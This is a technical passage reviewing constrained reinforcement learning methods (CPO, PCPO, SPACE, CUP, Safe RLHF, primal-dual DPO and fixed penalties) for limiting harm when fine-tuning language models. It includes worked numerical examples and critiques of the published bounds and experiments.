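CPO enforces the limit directly, which requires predicting the cost of a new policy $\pi$ using only data from the current policy $\pi_k$. The prediction uses the cost advantage $A_C^{\pi_k}(s,u)$, the expected extra cost of taking action $u$ in state $s$ and then following $\pi_k$, compared with following $\pi_k$ throughout. If the average cost from a state is 0.10, but 0.02 when the next action begins a refusal, that action has a cost advantage of −0.08.

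An identity that Sham Kakade and John Langford published in 2002 expresses the difference between two policies exactly:

$$J_C(\pi) - J_C(\pi_k) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\; \mathbb{E}_{s \sim d_{\pi},\, u \sim \pi}\left[A_C^{\pi_k}(s,u)\right].$$

Here $d_\pi$ is the discounted frequency with which the new policy visits each state. Nobody knows these frequencies before running the new policy, so CPO uses those of the current policy instead. The result is a surrogate for the new policy's cost:

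$$\hat{J}_C(\pi) = J_C(\pi_k) + \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\; \mathbb{E}_{s \sim d_{\pi_k},\, u \sim \pi}\left[A_C^{\pi_k}(s,u)\right].$$

At the current policy, the surrogate has the same value and the same gradient as the true cost. Further away, it can be wrong, because the new policy reaches different states. Achiam and colleagues prove that the true cost can exceed it by at most

$$\frac{\sqrt{2}\,\gamma\,\epsilon_C}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\bar{D}_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_k)},$$

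where $\bar{D}_{KL}$ is the KL divergence averaged over the states that the current policy visits. The factor $\epsilon_C$ is the largest size, over all states, of the new policy's average cost advantage.

If training added this worst-case error to the estimated cost, and made the matching correction to the reward, every exact update would satisfy the limit without lowering the reward. But when $\gamma$ is close to 1, the added terms are so large that the policy would barely move. CPO gives up that guarantee for larger steps. It maximises the reward surrogate under two conditions,

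$$\hat{J}_C(\pi) \le h \quad \text{and} \quad \bar{D}_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_k) \le \delta,$$

the second of which defines the trust region.

Even this problem is too expensive to solve exactly for a neural network. For small steps, CPO replaces the reward and cost surrogates with straight-line approximations and the KL divergence with a quadratic one. With $\Delta = \theta - \theta_k$ for the change in the weights, the problem becomes

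$$\max_\Delta \; g^T\Delta \quad \text{subject to} \quad a^T\Delta + b \le 0, \qquad \tfrac{1}{2}\Delta^T H \Delta \le \delta.$$

PCPO uses the same quantities and adds a matrix $L$. The last column gives values for a model with only two weights.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| $g$ | Gradient of the reward surrogate | (1, 0) |
| $a$ | Gradient of the cost surrogate | (0.6, 0.8) |
| $b$ | Current cost minus the limit, $J_C(\pi_k) - h$; negative if there is room to spare | −0.05 |
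| $H$ | Fisher information matrix, which converts a change in the weights into a KL divergence | identity |
| $\delta$ | Largest KL divergence allowed in one step | 0.02 |
| $L$ | How PCPO measures distance when it projects: the identity for L2 distance, $H$ for KL distance | identity |

The simplified problem is convex, and with a single cost limit it has an explicit solution. Computing that solution requires multiplying vectors by $H^{-1}$, the inverse of $H$. For a model with eight billion weights, $H$ would have $6.4 \times 10^{19}$ entries. CPO therefore uses the conjugate gradient method, which approximates these products without inverting the matrix. A line search then shortens the proposed step until it meets the original conditions, as estimated from samples.

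Sometimes no step can satisfy both conditions. Within the trust region, the estimated cost can fall by at most $\sqrt{2\delta\, a^T H^{-1} a}$, which is 0.2 in the example. If the policy is over its limit by more than that, CPO ignores the reward and takes the step that lowers the estimated cost fastest:

$$\Delta = -\sqrt{\frac{2\delta}{a^T H^{-1} a}}\; H^{-1} a.$$

If the policy were 0.3 over the limit, this step would be (−0.12, −0.16). It would leave the policy 0.1 over the limit and reduce the estimated reward by 0.12.

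### Stepping first and projecting afterwards

Yang, Narasimhan and colleagues (2020), in *Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization*, divide the update into two parts. PCPO first takes the best step for reward within the trust region and ignores the cost. If the result breaks the limit, it moves the policy to the nearest point that satisfies the linear estimate of the limit. The whole update is

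$$\theta_{k+1} = \theta_k + \eta H^{-1} g - \max\left(0,\; \frac{\eta\, a^T H^{-1} g + b}{a^T L^{-1} a}\right) L^{-1} a, \qquad \eta = \sqrt{\frac{2\delta}{g^T H^{-1} g}}.$$

The term $\eta H^{-1} g$ is the reward step, and $\eta$ scales it to reach the edge of the trust region. The numerator $\eta\, a^T H^{-1} g + b$ estimates how far the cost exceeds the limit after that step. If it is zero or negative, the maximum is zero and the update is the full reward step. Otherwise, the last term moves the weights back along $L^{-1}a$ until the estimated excess is gone.

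In the example, $\eta = \sqrt{0.04} = 0.2$, so the reward step is (0.2, 0). It raises the estimated cost by $0.6 \times 0.2 = 0.12$. The policy had only 0.05 to spare, so it is now 0.07 over the limit. Since $a$ has length 1, the correction is $0.07 \times (0.6, 0.8) = (0.042, 0.056)$, and the final step is

$$(0.2, 0) - (0.042, 0.056) = (0.158, -0.056).$$

This step changes the cost by $0.6 \times 0.158 - 0.8 \times 0.056 = 0.05$, which uses up the available room exactly.

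CPO would do slightly better here because it weighs reward and cost together. It would choose about (0.185, −0.076), which also lies on the limit but gains 0.185 in estimated reward instead of PCPO's 0.158. PCPO's step is only 0.168 long because the projection pulls it back inside the trust region and leaves the freed space unused.

PCPO has an advantage when the policy is far over its limit. At 0.3 over, its step is (−0.052, −0.336), which brings the estimated cost down to the limit at once and loses 0.052 in estimated reward, less than half of what CPO's recovery step loses. But the step has a KL divergence of 0.058, nearly three times $\delta$, so this quick recovery takes the policy outside the region where PCPO's linear estimates are most reliable. A normal CPO step can sometimes repair a small violation, as Achiam and colleagues point out, so the PCPO paper goes too far in describing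 CPO's problem as infeasible whenever the policy breaks the limit.

The choice of $L$ matters when some weights affect behaviour more than others. Suppose the second weight counts four times as much as the first in the KL divergence, so $H$ has diagonal entries 1 and 4. The reward step is still (0.2, 0). The L2 projection gives (0.158, −0.056) as before, while the KL projection gives about (0.119, −0.027). The KL correction moves the weights further but changes the model's probabilities less, because it relies more on the less sensitive weight. It also reduces the reward more in this example.

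The cost constraint in the main text of the PCPO paper omits the factor $1/(1-\gamma)$, although the proofs include it. An implementation needs this factor in the gradient $a$. Without it, every change in cost would appear 200 times too small at $\gamma = 0.995$.

### How far a single step can exceed the limit

CPO's theorem on cost concerns the exact trust-region problem, before the linear and quadratic approximations. Whenever the new policy solves that problem,

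$$J_C(\pi_{k+1}) \le h + \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\;\gamma\,\epsilon_C}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

PCPO has the same bound when it uses the KL projection and the current policy satisfies the limit. For a policy that already breaks it, Yang and colleagues prove

$$J_C(\pi_{k+1}) \le h + \frac{\sqrt{2\left(\delta + b_+^2\,\alpha_{KL}\right)}\;\gamma\,\epsilon_C}{(1-\gamma)^2}, \qquad \alpha_{KL} = \frac{1}{2\,a^T H^{-1} a},$$

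where $b_+$ is the current violation, or zero if there is none. The added term $b_+^2\,\alpha_{KL}$ is the KL divergence of the shortest move that removes the violation. In the two-weight example with a violation of 0.3, it is 0.045, which raises the total under the square root from 0.02 to 0.065 and makes the worst-case excess 1.8 times as large if $\epsilon_C$ stays the same.

These theorems cap how far a policy can exceed its constraint limit after one update, but the cap can be very loose. With $\gamma = 0.995$ and $\delta = 0.01$, the settings in CPO's experiments, the policy may exceed its limit by up to about 5,600 times $\epsilon_C$. The limits in those experiments ranged from 0.1 to 10. PCPO's robot experiments used a $\delta$ of 0.0001, which reduces the factor to about 560.

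The proofs also assume that the advantages and costs are known exactly, but the software has to estimate them from samples. PCPO's proofs further assume that the set of policies within the limit is convex, which is rarely true for neural networks, and that steps are small enough for the KL divergence to be nearly the same in both directions.

PCPO's result for a violating policy also bounds the lost reward, but this bound appears to be wrong. It implies that the loss approaches zero as $\gamma$ does. But a policy that earns its reward by breaking the limit has to give up some of that reward to comply, whatever $\gamma$ is. The proof reuses an argument for policies already within the limit, where a KL projection can't lower the estimated reward. The policy in the example started 0.3 over the limit and lost 0.052 in reward. The bound on cost does not depend on that argument.

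### What the experiments measured

Because the theorems give such loose guarantees, the case for both methods rests mainly on experiments. Achiam and colleagues trained a point mass, the four-legged robot and a simple humanoid. In one task, the agent had to run in a circle while staying within a safe zone. In the other, it gained 10 points for each apple it collected and incurred a cost of 1 for each bomb. CPO kept the cost close to the limit throughout training. A method that adjusts its penalty weight during training usually ended within the limit but exceeded it earlier in the run.

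Most of those results concern a padded version of the cost. The padding in CPO is the predicted probability that the agent will soon enter an unsafe state, added so that training reacts before a violation happens. Policies trained with padding almost fully respected the original limit, and policies trained without it came close to doing so. Language model developers could add a similar margin by training towards a stricter limit than the one the release has to meet.

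Yang and colleagues compared PCPO with CPO on similar circle and gathering tasks and on two traffic simulations. In one simulation, the agent controls the lights on a grid of roads and earns reward for traffic flow, but no light may stay red for more than seven seconds. In the other, the agent steers autonomous vehicles through a bottleneck and must not hold human drivers at low speed for more than ten seconds. On average, PCPO had 3.5 times fewer constraint violations than CPO and about 15% more reward. For the same gain in reward, it had 66 times fewer violations in the point-mass circle task and 15 times fewer in the point-mass gathering task.

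CPO ran without its padded cost in this comparison, and each result averages only five runs. The KL projection, which is the version the theorems cover, improved its reward more steadily than the L2 projection but generally did worse at keeping to the limit.

In the traffic-light task, PCPO with the KL projection broke the limit more often than an algorithm that ignored it. The researchers traced this to the conjugate gradient method, which they had run for only 10 iterations per update to save time. Because $H$ was badly conditioned, this gave an inaccurate direction for reducing cost. Running 20 iterations gave a more accurate direction and fewer violations. A correct formula can therefore make a policy less safe when the software solves it too roughly.

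All of these networks were tiny, with two hidden layers of 16 to 64 units and about 3,000 to 9,000 weights, depending on the task. Llama-3.1-8B has roughly a million times as many. Ten rounds were too few even for the traffic-light network, which was among the smallest, so there is little reason to expect ten to be enough for a language model.

### Using an earlier policy that breaks the limit

An earlier release can guide training even when it doesn't meet the new limit. Suppose a developer sets a ceiling on malware answers that is lower than the current release's rate. Staying close to that release would preserve its abilities, but also its failures. PCPO's four developers took up this conflict in a follow-up, Yang, Rosca and colleagues (2020), in *Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constraint-mismatched Baseline Policies*. Their algorithm, SPACE, adds a baseline policy $\pi_B$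 and a limit on the distance from it:

$$J_D(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t D_{KL}\big(\pi(s_t) \,\|\, \pi_B(s_t)\big)\right] \le h_D.$$

Each SPACE update takes a reward step, projects the policy onto the region around the baseline, and then projects it onto the set of policies that satisfy the cost limit. The cost projection comes last, so safety takes priority if the two projections conflict.

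A fixed region around an unsafe baseline might contain no acceptable policy. SPACE therefore starts with a small region, whose size is set by $h_D$, and enlarges it whenever the cost has risen or the reward has fallen since the previous update. The new value is $h_D + v\,(J_C(\pi_k) - h)^2$, where $v$ is a positive constant, so the region grows more when the policy's cost is further from the limit $h$. The researchers prove that a large enough increase makes the region overlap with the set of policies that meet the cost limit.

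In a car-racing task that allowed the car to brake at most five times, the baseline policy came from a human player's driving. It earned very little reward and did not solve the task. SPACE moved towards this policy early in training and away from it later, and ended with a much higher reward. Across five tasks, SPACE averaged 40% more reward and ten times fewer violations than methods that combined CPO or PCPO with imitation of the baseline. In the traffic-light task, it earned less reward than the other methods, whose policies exceeded that task's constraint limit. In the circle task, adjusting $h_D$ gave SPACE 2.3 times as much reward as keeping it fixed.

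In tests on the circle and gathering tasks, SPACE met the limit with both an overly cautious baseline and one that broke the limit. Reward rose faster with the unsafe baseline at first, but faster with the cautious one later.

The speed gains may not carry over to fine-tuning. The experiments assumed that training couldn't start from the baseline's weights, but a fine-tuned model normally starts from the reference release and has its abilities from the first step. A developer could still borrow the order of the projections and the rule for relaxing the distance limit.

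The published formula computes both projections from the same reward step, so it leaves out any cost that the move towards the baseline adds. In the two-weight example, if this move raises the second weight by 0.05, it adds $0.8 \times 0.05 = 0.04$ to the estimated cost, and the formula leaves the policy 0.04 over the limit. This error is most likely with an unsafe baseline, which is the case SPACE is meant to handle. It can be avoided by completing the baseline projection first and calculating the cost projection from the result.

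SPACE may never enlarge the region enough to include the best policy. Its developers suggest running it again with the newly trained policy as the baseline, much as a company would use each release as the baseline for the next. Replacing the baseline does not by itself let costs gradually rise, because the cost limit $h$ stays fixed.

### Later criticism and alternatives

The main technical objection to CPO and PCPO is that they replace curved, irregular limits with linear approximations. Yang, Ji and colleagues (2022), a different team from PCPO's, argue in *Constrained Update Projection Approach to Safe Policy Optimization* that no theory shows how large the error is. Their alternative, CUP, also takes a reward step and then projects, but it does both with ordinary gradient steps and doesn't need to invert $H$. They tested the methods on five simulated robots and averaged the cost over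 the last 500 training iterations of ten runs.

| Task | Cost limit | CPO | PCPO | CUP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 103 | 120.8 | 174.8 | 99.1 |
| Hopper | 83 | 76.6 | 36.6 | 80.0 |
| Swimmer | 24.5 | 42.1 | 74.4 | 23.3 |
| Humanoid | 20 | 26.1 | 48.7 | 19.9 |
| Humanoid in a circle | 50 | 43.6 | 50.8 | 48.2 |

CPO exceeded the limit on three tasks and PCPO on four, although PCPO's excess in the circle task was well within the variation between runs. PCPO also had a higher cost than CPO on every task but Hopper, whereas its developers had found the reverse. On Ant, it also earned less reward, averaging 91 against CPO's 1,030.

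The PCPO paper had already addressed this objection, arguing that a linear estimate is accurate enough when $\delta$ is small. That is true of a single step, but small steps slow training, and errors can still build up over thousands of them. CPO also uses a line search and a padded cost to guard against such errors. The comparison also depends on how carefully the competing methods were tuned in the CUP experiments. Still, the results are a good reason not to assume that PCPO will satisfy a limit on a new task.

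CUP's bound on the excess cost grows with the number of possible states unless one setting is zero, in which case the formula reduces to CPO's. For a language model, the states are all the possible prompts and partial responses, so the bound would be useless at any nonzero value.

A 2026 alternative avoids $H$ altogether. Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026), in *CSPO*, object to the cost of inverting the matrix and cite evidence that simpler methods often perform as well. They begin with Lagrangian training, which raises a penalty weight while the policy is over its limit and lowers it while there is room to spare. The weight reacts late, so the policy tends to swing between unsafe and overly cautious. CSPO adds a correction that acts only during a violation. For a violation $c$ with gradient $\nabla c$, the correction aims for the weight change

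$$\Delta = -\kappa\,\frac{c}{\|\nabla c\|^2}\,\nabla c,$$

where $\kappa$ is the fraction of the violation to remove. With $\kappa = 1$, this is PCPO's L2 projection for a policy that is over its limit. Belouadah and colleagues use a smaller fraction because noisy gradient estimates make a full correction risky, and they build it into the training loss instead of applying it as a separate step.

In their navigation and locomotion experiments, CSPO returned to safety faster than other penalty methods and kept more of its reward. They also prove that the correction does not change which points satisfy the original problem's standard optimality conditions. That result concerns where training can end and does not limit the cost during training. Since the correction is zero until the estimated cost passes the limit, only the slower penalty weight can hold the policy back before then. A robot that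 learns in the physical world can do damage at any step, but this may be acceptable for fine-tuning, because a developer can discard unsafe intermediate versions and users only interact with the released one.

None of these methods fixes the problem with averages. Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, extend CPO to limit the probability that the total cost of a run exceeds a level $\ell$. Counting the runs above $\ell$ gives very little to learn from when violations are rare, so they use the mean $\mu$ and the standard deviation $\sigma$ of the cost. By Cantelli's inequality, the probability is at most $\alpha$ if

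$$\left(\frac{1}{\alpha} - 1\right)\sigma^2 \le (\ell - \mu)^2 \quad \text{and} \quad \mu \le \ell.$$

Because this holds for any distribution with a finite mean and variance, it is strict. For $\alpha = 0.05$, the mean has to be 4.4 standard deviations below $\ell$, whereas 1.6 would be enough for normally distributed costs. A developer who used the method would therefore give up some usefulness to satisfy a stronger condition than the one they set.

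CPO's surrogate requires a simple sum of the costs at each step, and the variance isn't one, so Tangri and Calliess add the cost so far to the state. If no step within the trust region can satisfy both conditions, their algorithm, Canary, first brings the mean below $\ell$, then reduces the risk of high costs, and then returns to improving the reward. They report that it was the only method in their tests to meet the limit reliably in all three environments. Like CPO's theorem, their bounds on violations during training leave out estimation error, and they acknowledge that no single update is guaranteed to meet the limit.

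A developer could apply the same condition to regressions by defining the cost as the worsening on each prompt. In the earlier example, the candidate worsens by 1.2 nats on 5% of items, which gives a mean cost of 0.06 nats and a standard deviation of 0.26. At that mean, Cantelli's condition guarantees that at most 1% of items worsen by more than 1 nat only if the standard deviation is below 0.095, so it would reject the candidate.

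## Training on human preferences under a limit on harm

CPO and PCPO require calculations with an enormous matrix at every step. Lagrangian training, the starting point for CSPO, avoids this by adding a penalty for harm to the training objective and adjusting the penalty's weight during training. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2024) used this method in *Safe RLHF*, which they believe was the first work to combine safe reinforcement learning with training on human preferences.

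### Separate scores for helpfulness and harm

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually starts with people comparing two responses to the same prompt. A reward model learns to predict their choices, and its score becomes the reward. If people give only one overall preference, each must decide how much harm a helpful answer may contain.

Dai and colleagues asked crowdworkers to judge helpfulness and harm separately. The workers labelled a response safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, and then ranked pairs of responses on each quality. They agreed with one another 69.0% of the time on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety, but only 61.7% when they gave a single overall preference.

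The helpfulness rankings train a reward model $R(x,y)$. The harm rankings and safety labels train a cost model $C(x,y)$. For a pair in which people ranked $y_1$ as more harmful than $y_2$, the cost model minimises

$$-\log\sigma\big(C(x,y_1)-C(x,y_2)\big)-\log\sigma\big(s_1\,C(x,y_1)\big)-\log\sigma\big(s_2\,C(x,y_2)\big),$$

where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$, and $s$ is +1 for a harmful response and −1 for a safe one. The ranking term gives the more harmful response the higher cost. The label terms make zero the boundary, with harmful responses above it and safe ones below. A model trained on the rankings alone classified only 55.4% of responses correctly, and no threshold separated the safe from the harmful. A limit on cost would have meant little with such a model.

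### How the multiplier works

Ideally, every response would have a negative cost. Reinforcement learning can't easily enforce that, so Dai and colleagues limit the average. As in CPO, the aim is to maximise $J_R(\theta)$ subject to $J_C(\theta)\le h$. The Lagrangian form of this problem is

$$\min_\theta\;\max_{\lambda\ge 0}\;\; -J_R(\theta)+\lambda\,\big(J_C(\theta)-h\big).$$

The Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ sets how much weight cost has against reward. For a policy over the limit, a larger $\lambda$ always makes the total worse, so the minimisation avoids such policies. For a policy under the limit, the total is worst when $\lambda$ is zero, so only the reward counts.

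Training alternates between the weights and the price. The weights change by proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm that discourages large changes in any token's probability within one update. The price then changes according to

$$\ln\lambda_{k+1}=\ln\lambda_k+\alpha\,\lambda_k\,\big(\bar{C}_k-h\big),$$

where $\bar{C}_k$ is a moving average of recent costs and $\alpha$ sets the speed. Working with the logarithm keeps $\lambda$ positive. The software also divides the whole objective by $1+\lambda$, which gives reward a weight of $1/(1+\lambda)$ and cost a weight of $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$.

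The example below uses invented costs and the settings from the last round of the experiment, which were $h=-3$, $\alpha=0.04$ and a starting multiplier of 1.

| Step | Average cost | Excess over the limit | $\lambda$ before | $\lambda$ after | New weight on cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | +2 | 1.000 | 1.083 | 52.0% |
| 2 | −2 | +1 | 1.083 | 1.131 | 53.1% |
| 3 | −4 | −1 | 1.131 | 1.081 | 52.0% |

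At the third step the model is well within its limit, but $\lambda$ is still higher than at the start. The opposite lag, in which $\lambda$ is still too low after the model exceeds the limit, is more dangerous. Each update to $\lambda$ is scaled by $\lambda$ itself, so it recovers slowly when it is small. If a long period within the limit has reduced $\lambda$ to 0.05 and the cost then stays 2 above the limit, $\lambda$ needs about 240 updates to get back to 1. A plain rule that adds $\alpha(\bar{C}_k-h)$ to $\lambda$ would need 12. The published training curve for the first round covers only about 300 updates.

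### Setting the limit from the reference release

Dai and colleagues chose their limits by hand. A developer who wants to limit regression could instead set $h$ to the reference release's measured cost plus the tolerance, as with CPO and PCPO. Dai and colleagues did not test this adaptation of Safe RLHF. If the reference release has an average cost of −3.0 and the tolerance is 0.2, the limit is −2.8, and training proceeds as before.

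Safe RLHF trains a new cost model in every round, so a cost of −3 may not mean the same thing from one round to the next. A developer who changes the cost model has to rescore the reference release's responses and recalculate $h$.

A tolerance of 0.2 is also hard to interpret, because these costs aren't failure rates. Using $\sigma(C)$ as the cost would help, because the label terms train it to approximate the probability that a response is harmful. A tolerance of 0.005 would then allow a rise of roughly half a percentage point. The approximation is rough because the ranking term also affects the scores.

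### Three rounds of Safe RLHF

The experiment is a small example of successive releases. It began with Alpaca-7B, a version of Meta's first LLaMA model fine-tuned on the Alpaca instructions, and produced Beaver-v1, Beaver-v2 and Beaver-v3 over three rounds. Each round started from the previous round's model and used a KL penalty to keep the new model close to it. Before the second and third rounds, researchers attacked the latest model and added successful attack prompts to the training data. One such prompt led Beaver-v1 to describe suitable murder weapons while refusing to name an ideal one.

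| | Beaver-v1 | Beaver-v2 | Beaver-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 5,318 | 4,893 | 5,550 |
| Prompts from attacks | 0 | 464 | 636 |
| Labelled response pairs | 31,335 | 30,523 | 33,300 |
| Harmful responses in those pairs | 51% | 30% | 11% |
| Limit on average cost | 0 | −3 | −3 |
| Starting multiplier | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Cost model's accuracy on safety labels | 95.6% | 84.5% | 85.9% |

Calculated from the published counts of safe and unsafe pairs, the share of harmful responses from the model entering each round was about 51% for Alpaca-7B, 30% for Beaver-v1 and 11% for Beaver-v2. These figures are not a controlled comparison, because the mix of prompts changed between rounds. On a common evaluation set, crowdworkers judged 53.08% of Alpaca-7B's responses harmful and 2.45% of Beaver-v3's.

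Helpfulness improved too. Dai and colleagues converted pairwise preferences into Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. Based on human judgments, Beaver-v3 rated 364 points above Alpaca-7B for helpfulness and 238 points above for harmlessness. Those gaps imply that people would prefer Beaver-v3 about 89% of the time for helpfulness and 80% for harmlessness. With GPT-4 as the judge, the gaps were 245 and 268 points.

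The first round lowered the measured harm of responses, the second reduced the number of harmful responses that remained, and the third mainly raised helpfulness while most responses stayed harmless. A limit on harm should work this way, because training doesn't reward extra caution once a model meets the limit.

It is less clear how much of this the multiplier achieved, because Dai and colleagues also compared checkpoints within each run and chose one that had trained enough without exploiting errors in the reward and cost models. To test the multiplier directly, they trained models with seven fixed weights on cost, from 0.01 to 100. Very low and very high weights improved one quality at the expense of the other, and weights of 1 and 2 still gave smaller improvements than Safe RLHF. In theory, though, a fixed weight equal to the right multiplier leads to the same optimum, so the advantage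 of Safe RLHF may be that it finds that weight automatically.

Each round took about three weeks of human annotation and checking, but only 10 to 20 hours of training. The labels cost about $70,000 in total.

The Beaver models, which had seven billion parameters and were trained only on single exchanges, are now of historical interest, but their reward and cost models have remained in use. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) uses them to train new models and to evaluate the results. *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (2026) uses later versions as judges, and replaces GPT-4 with GPT-5.1 for direct comparisons. An evaluation that uses the same cost model as training can't detect harm that the cost model misses.

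Other researchers have changed the method. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) extends it to models that take images as well as text. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) applies the trade-off while the model generates text, without changing the model's weights. That paper also describes two earlier successors to the method: HC-RLHF, which requires high confidence that the model is safe, and SafeDPO, which replaces reinforcement learning with supervised training.

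### Swings, averages and wrong costs

The swings typical of Lagrangian training appear even in a small example. Suppose a model has a single weight $w$, its reward and its harm score both equal $w$, and the limit on the harm score is zero. The best choice is $w=0$, with the multiplier $\lambda=1$. Each training step adds $0.5(1-\lambda)$ to $w$ and $0.5w$ to $\lambda$, and $\lambda$ can't go below zero.

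Starting from $w=1$ and $\lambda=1$, the first step doesn't reduce the violation, because the multiplier has not yet risen. The model gets under the limit on the fourth step, but by then the multiplier is 2.5, and $w$ keeps falling to about −2.2. The multiplier then drops to zero, and $w$ climbs to about 1.5, which is further over the limit than where it started. Smaller steps reduce these swings, and so does a KL penalty, which keeps the policy from moving ever further in one direction.

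Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning*, prove that a similar alternating method converges to a stationary point, where small changes no longer help. Their proof requires the objective to be strongly concave in the variable corresponding to the multiplier. A Lagrangian is only linear in $\lambda$, so the theorem does not cover plain multiplier training, although they present constrained reinforcement learning as a special case of their framework.

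Even perfectly stable training would limit only the average cost of a model's responses. In the second and third Beaver rounds, that limit was −3. A model could meet it even if half its responses were harmful, with a cost of +4 each, as long as the other half had a cost of −10 each.

The cost model also made errors, misclassifying about one response in seven in those two rounds. That error rate is several times Beaver-v3's final rate of harm. Training tends to make such errors matter more because it favours any response with a low cost, including harmful ones that the cost model misclassifies.

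*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues, 2025) argues that the Safe RLHF cost model has a structural flaw because $k$ responses to a prompt give $k(k-1)/2$ comparisons but only $k$ safety labels. The rankings could then outweigh the labels and give a safe response a positive cost. The published Safe RLHF loss does not have this imbalance, because it counts both responses' labels again for every pair. Provided the rankings agreed with the labels, if a safe response's cost reached zero, its label would push the cost down at least as hard as the rankings pushed it up.

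They also complain that the cost model reacts to alarming words instead of meaning. For example, it scored a response as unsafe for advising a user to call a locksmith. Of 1,000 responses from Safe RLHF, it marked only 94 as safe, though experts confirmed that at least 714 were. On the over-refusal test XSTest, it classified only 32 of 450 responses correctly. These results are so far from the accuracy Dai and colleagues measured that the teams may have formatted the inputs or set the threshold differently. The locksmith example is plausible, but the totals are weak evidence of how often the model makes such mistakes.

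### Preference training with a convergence proof

Du, Kong and Srikant (2025), in *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment*, keep the changing multiplier but avoid training separate reward and cost models. They build on direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model directly on preference pairs. DPO relies on a formula for the policy that maximises a score while paying a KL penalty of strength $\beta$. With a score of $r-\lambda c$, for reward $r$ and cost $c$, the best policy is

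$$\pi(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{ref}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)-\lambda c(x,y)}{\beta}\right).$$

Let $\pi_R$ be the best policy for reward alone, with $\lambda=0$. Dividing one formula by the other removes both the reward and $\pi_{ref}$, and leaves the difference in cost between two responses:

$$c(x,y_1)-c(x,y_2)=\frac{\beta}{\lambda}\left[\ln\frac{\pi_R(y_1\mid x)}{\pi(y_1\mid x)}-\ln\frac{\pi_R(y_2\mid x)}{\pi(y_2\mid x)}\right].$$

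The method first trains $\pi_R$ on helpfulness preferences. It then trains $\pi$ on harm preferences, using the right-hand side in place of a cost model's scores. This makes the more harmful response less likely than it was under $\pi_R$. If $\lambda=\beta$ and two responses differ in cost by 3, the odds of the more harmful one fall by a factor of about 20. People then label samples from the new model as safe or unsafe. The multiplier rises or falls with the estimated cost, and training on harm preferences starts again.

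The convergence proof assumes that at least one policy keeps harm strictly below the limit (Slater's condition), as a model that refuses harmful requests could. It also assumes that the developer knows an upper bound for the multiplier and that people's choices follow the logistic formula behind DPO. Under these assumptions, harm after $K$ rounds exceeds the limit by at most a term proportional to $1/\sqrt{K}$ plus errors from limited data. Halving the first term takes four times as many rounds, each of which trains a language model.

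The guarantee applies to a policy drawn at random from all $K$ rounds, not to the last one. Its data error also includes the square root of the number of possible prompts and responses. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about $10^{45}$ possible ten-token responses, so no realistic dataset would make the bound useful for a language model.

In most of their experiments, Du and colleagues fixed $\lambda$ at 1, 2, 3 or 4, so they did not run the loop the theorem describes. When scored by the first Beaver reward and cost models, these fixed versions beat all the other methods on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, but Beaver-v3 scored higher on the Safe RLHF test prompts. A version with a changing multiplier improved on the $\lambda=2$ model in less than an hour of extra training, but it needed a cost model. The fixed versions' clearest practical advantage is lower memory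 use, since they could train on a single 96-gigabyte processor and Safe RLHF could not.

### Training with a fixed penalty

Pandit and colleagues remove the changing multiplier. They maximise

$$J_R(\theta)-\lambda\,\max\big(0,\;J_C(\theta)-h\big)$$

with a constant $\lambda$. The penalty disappears below the limit and applies at full strength as soon as the average cost exceeds it. In the one-weight example, a penalty of 2 takes $w$ from 1 to 0 in two steps, after which it moves between 0 and 0.5. With a penalty of 0.5, $w$ keeps rising and never complies. The penalty has to exceed the right multiplier, which is 1 in this case and which a developer doesn't normally know in advance.

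Their theorem gives a sufficient size for the penalty $\lambda$. If rewards lie between $-R_{max}$ and $R_{max}$ and $\lambda\ge R_{max}/\varepsilon$, the policy that maximises the objective exceeds the limit by at most $\varepsilon$ and earns at least as much reward as the best compliant policy. This lower bound on $\lambda$ appears to be too small by a factor of two. Breaking the limit can raise the reward from $-R_{max}$ to $R_{max}$, a gain of $2R_{max}$, so the penalty must satisfy $\lambda\ge 2R_{max}/\varepsilon$. With rewards between −5 and 5 and an allowed excess of 0.1, the penalty must be at least 100.

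The theorem also requires training to find the exact optimum, which PPO doesn't guarantee. The researchers chose a moderate penalty by experiment, without using $R_{max}$. The theorem therefore doesn't justify their claim of guaranteed compliance for the model they trained.

In human comparisons on 1,172 prompts, counting ties as half a win, that model scored 59% against Safe RLHF for harmlessness and 54% for helpfulness. Against SACPO, a DPO-based method, it scored 60% for helpfulness but only 52% for harmlessness, a lead small enough to be chance. On 120 jailbreak prompts, which disguise a harmful request, it gave 106 safe responses and Safe RLHF gave 22. However, those responses were judged by the new cost model, which had also guided this model's training. The model differed from Safe RLHF in both its cost model and its penalty, so the comparison can't show how much the fixed penalty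 contributed.

### Comparison with projection

| Method | Guarantee during training | Guarantee at the end | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPO, and PCPO with KL projection | Excess cost after each update stays below a known but loose bound | The same bound for the last update | Exact updates and cost estimates |
| Safe RLHF | None | None | |
| Primal-dual DPO | None for an individual round | Excess of a random mixture of all rounds shrinks with more rounds and data | A strictly safe policy exists, and the data cover the possible responses |
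| Fixed penalty | None | Excess is at most $2R_{max}/\lambda$ | Training finds the exact optimum |

These guarantees concern expected cost, so none limits the harm in a single response. The guarantee for primal-dual DPO also averages over the models produced in different training rounds. If two of four rounds produce a model one unit over the limit and the other two produce a model one unit under it, the average cost meets the limit. But a developer who releases one of the four at random has a 50% chance of releasing a model that exceeds it.

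Projection is the only approach with a bound on every update. But developers can discard unsafe intermediate versions, so a simpler method that fluctuates during training can be acceptable if they measure how harmful the finished model's responses are on new prompts.

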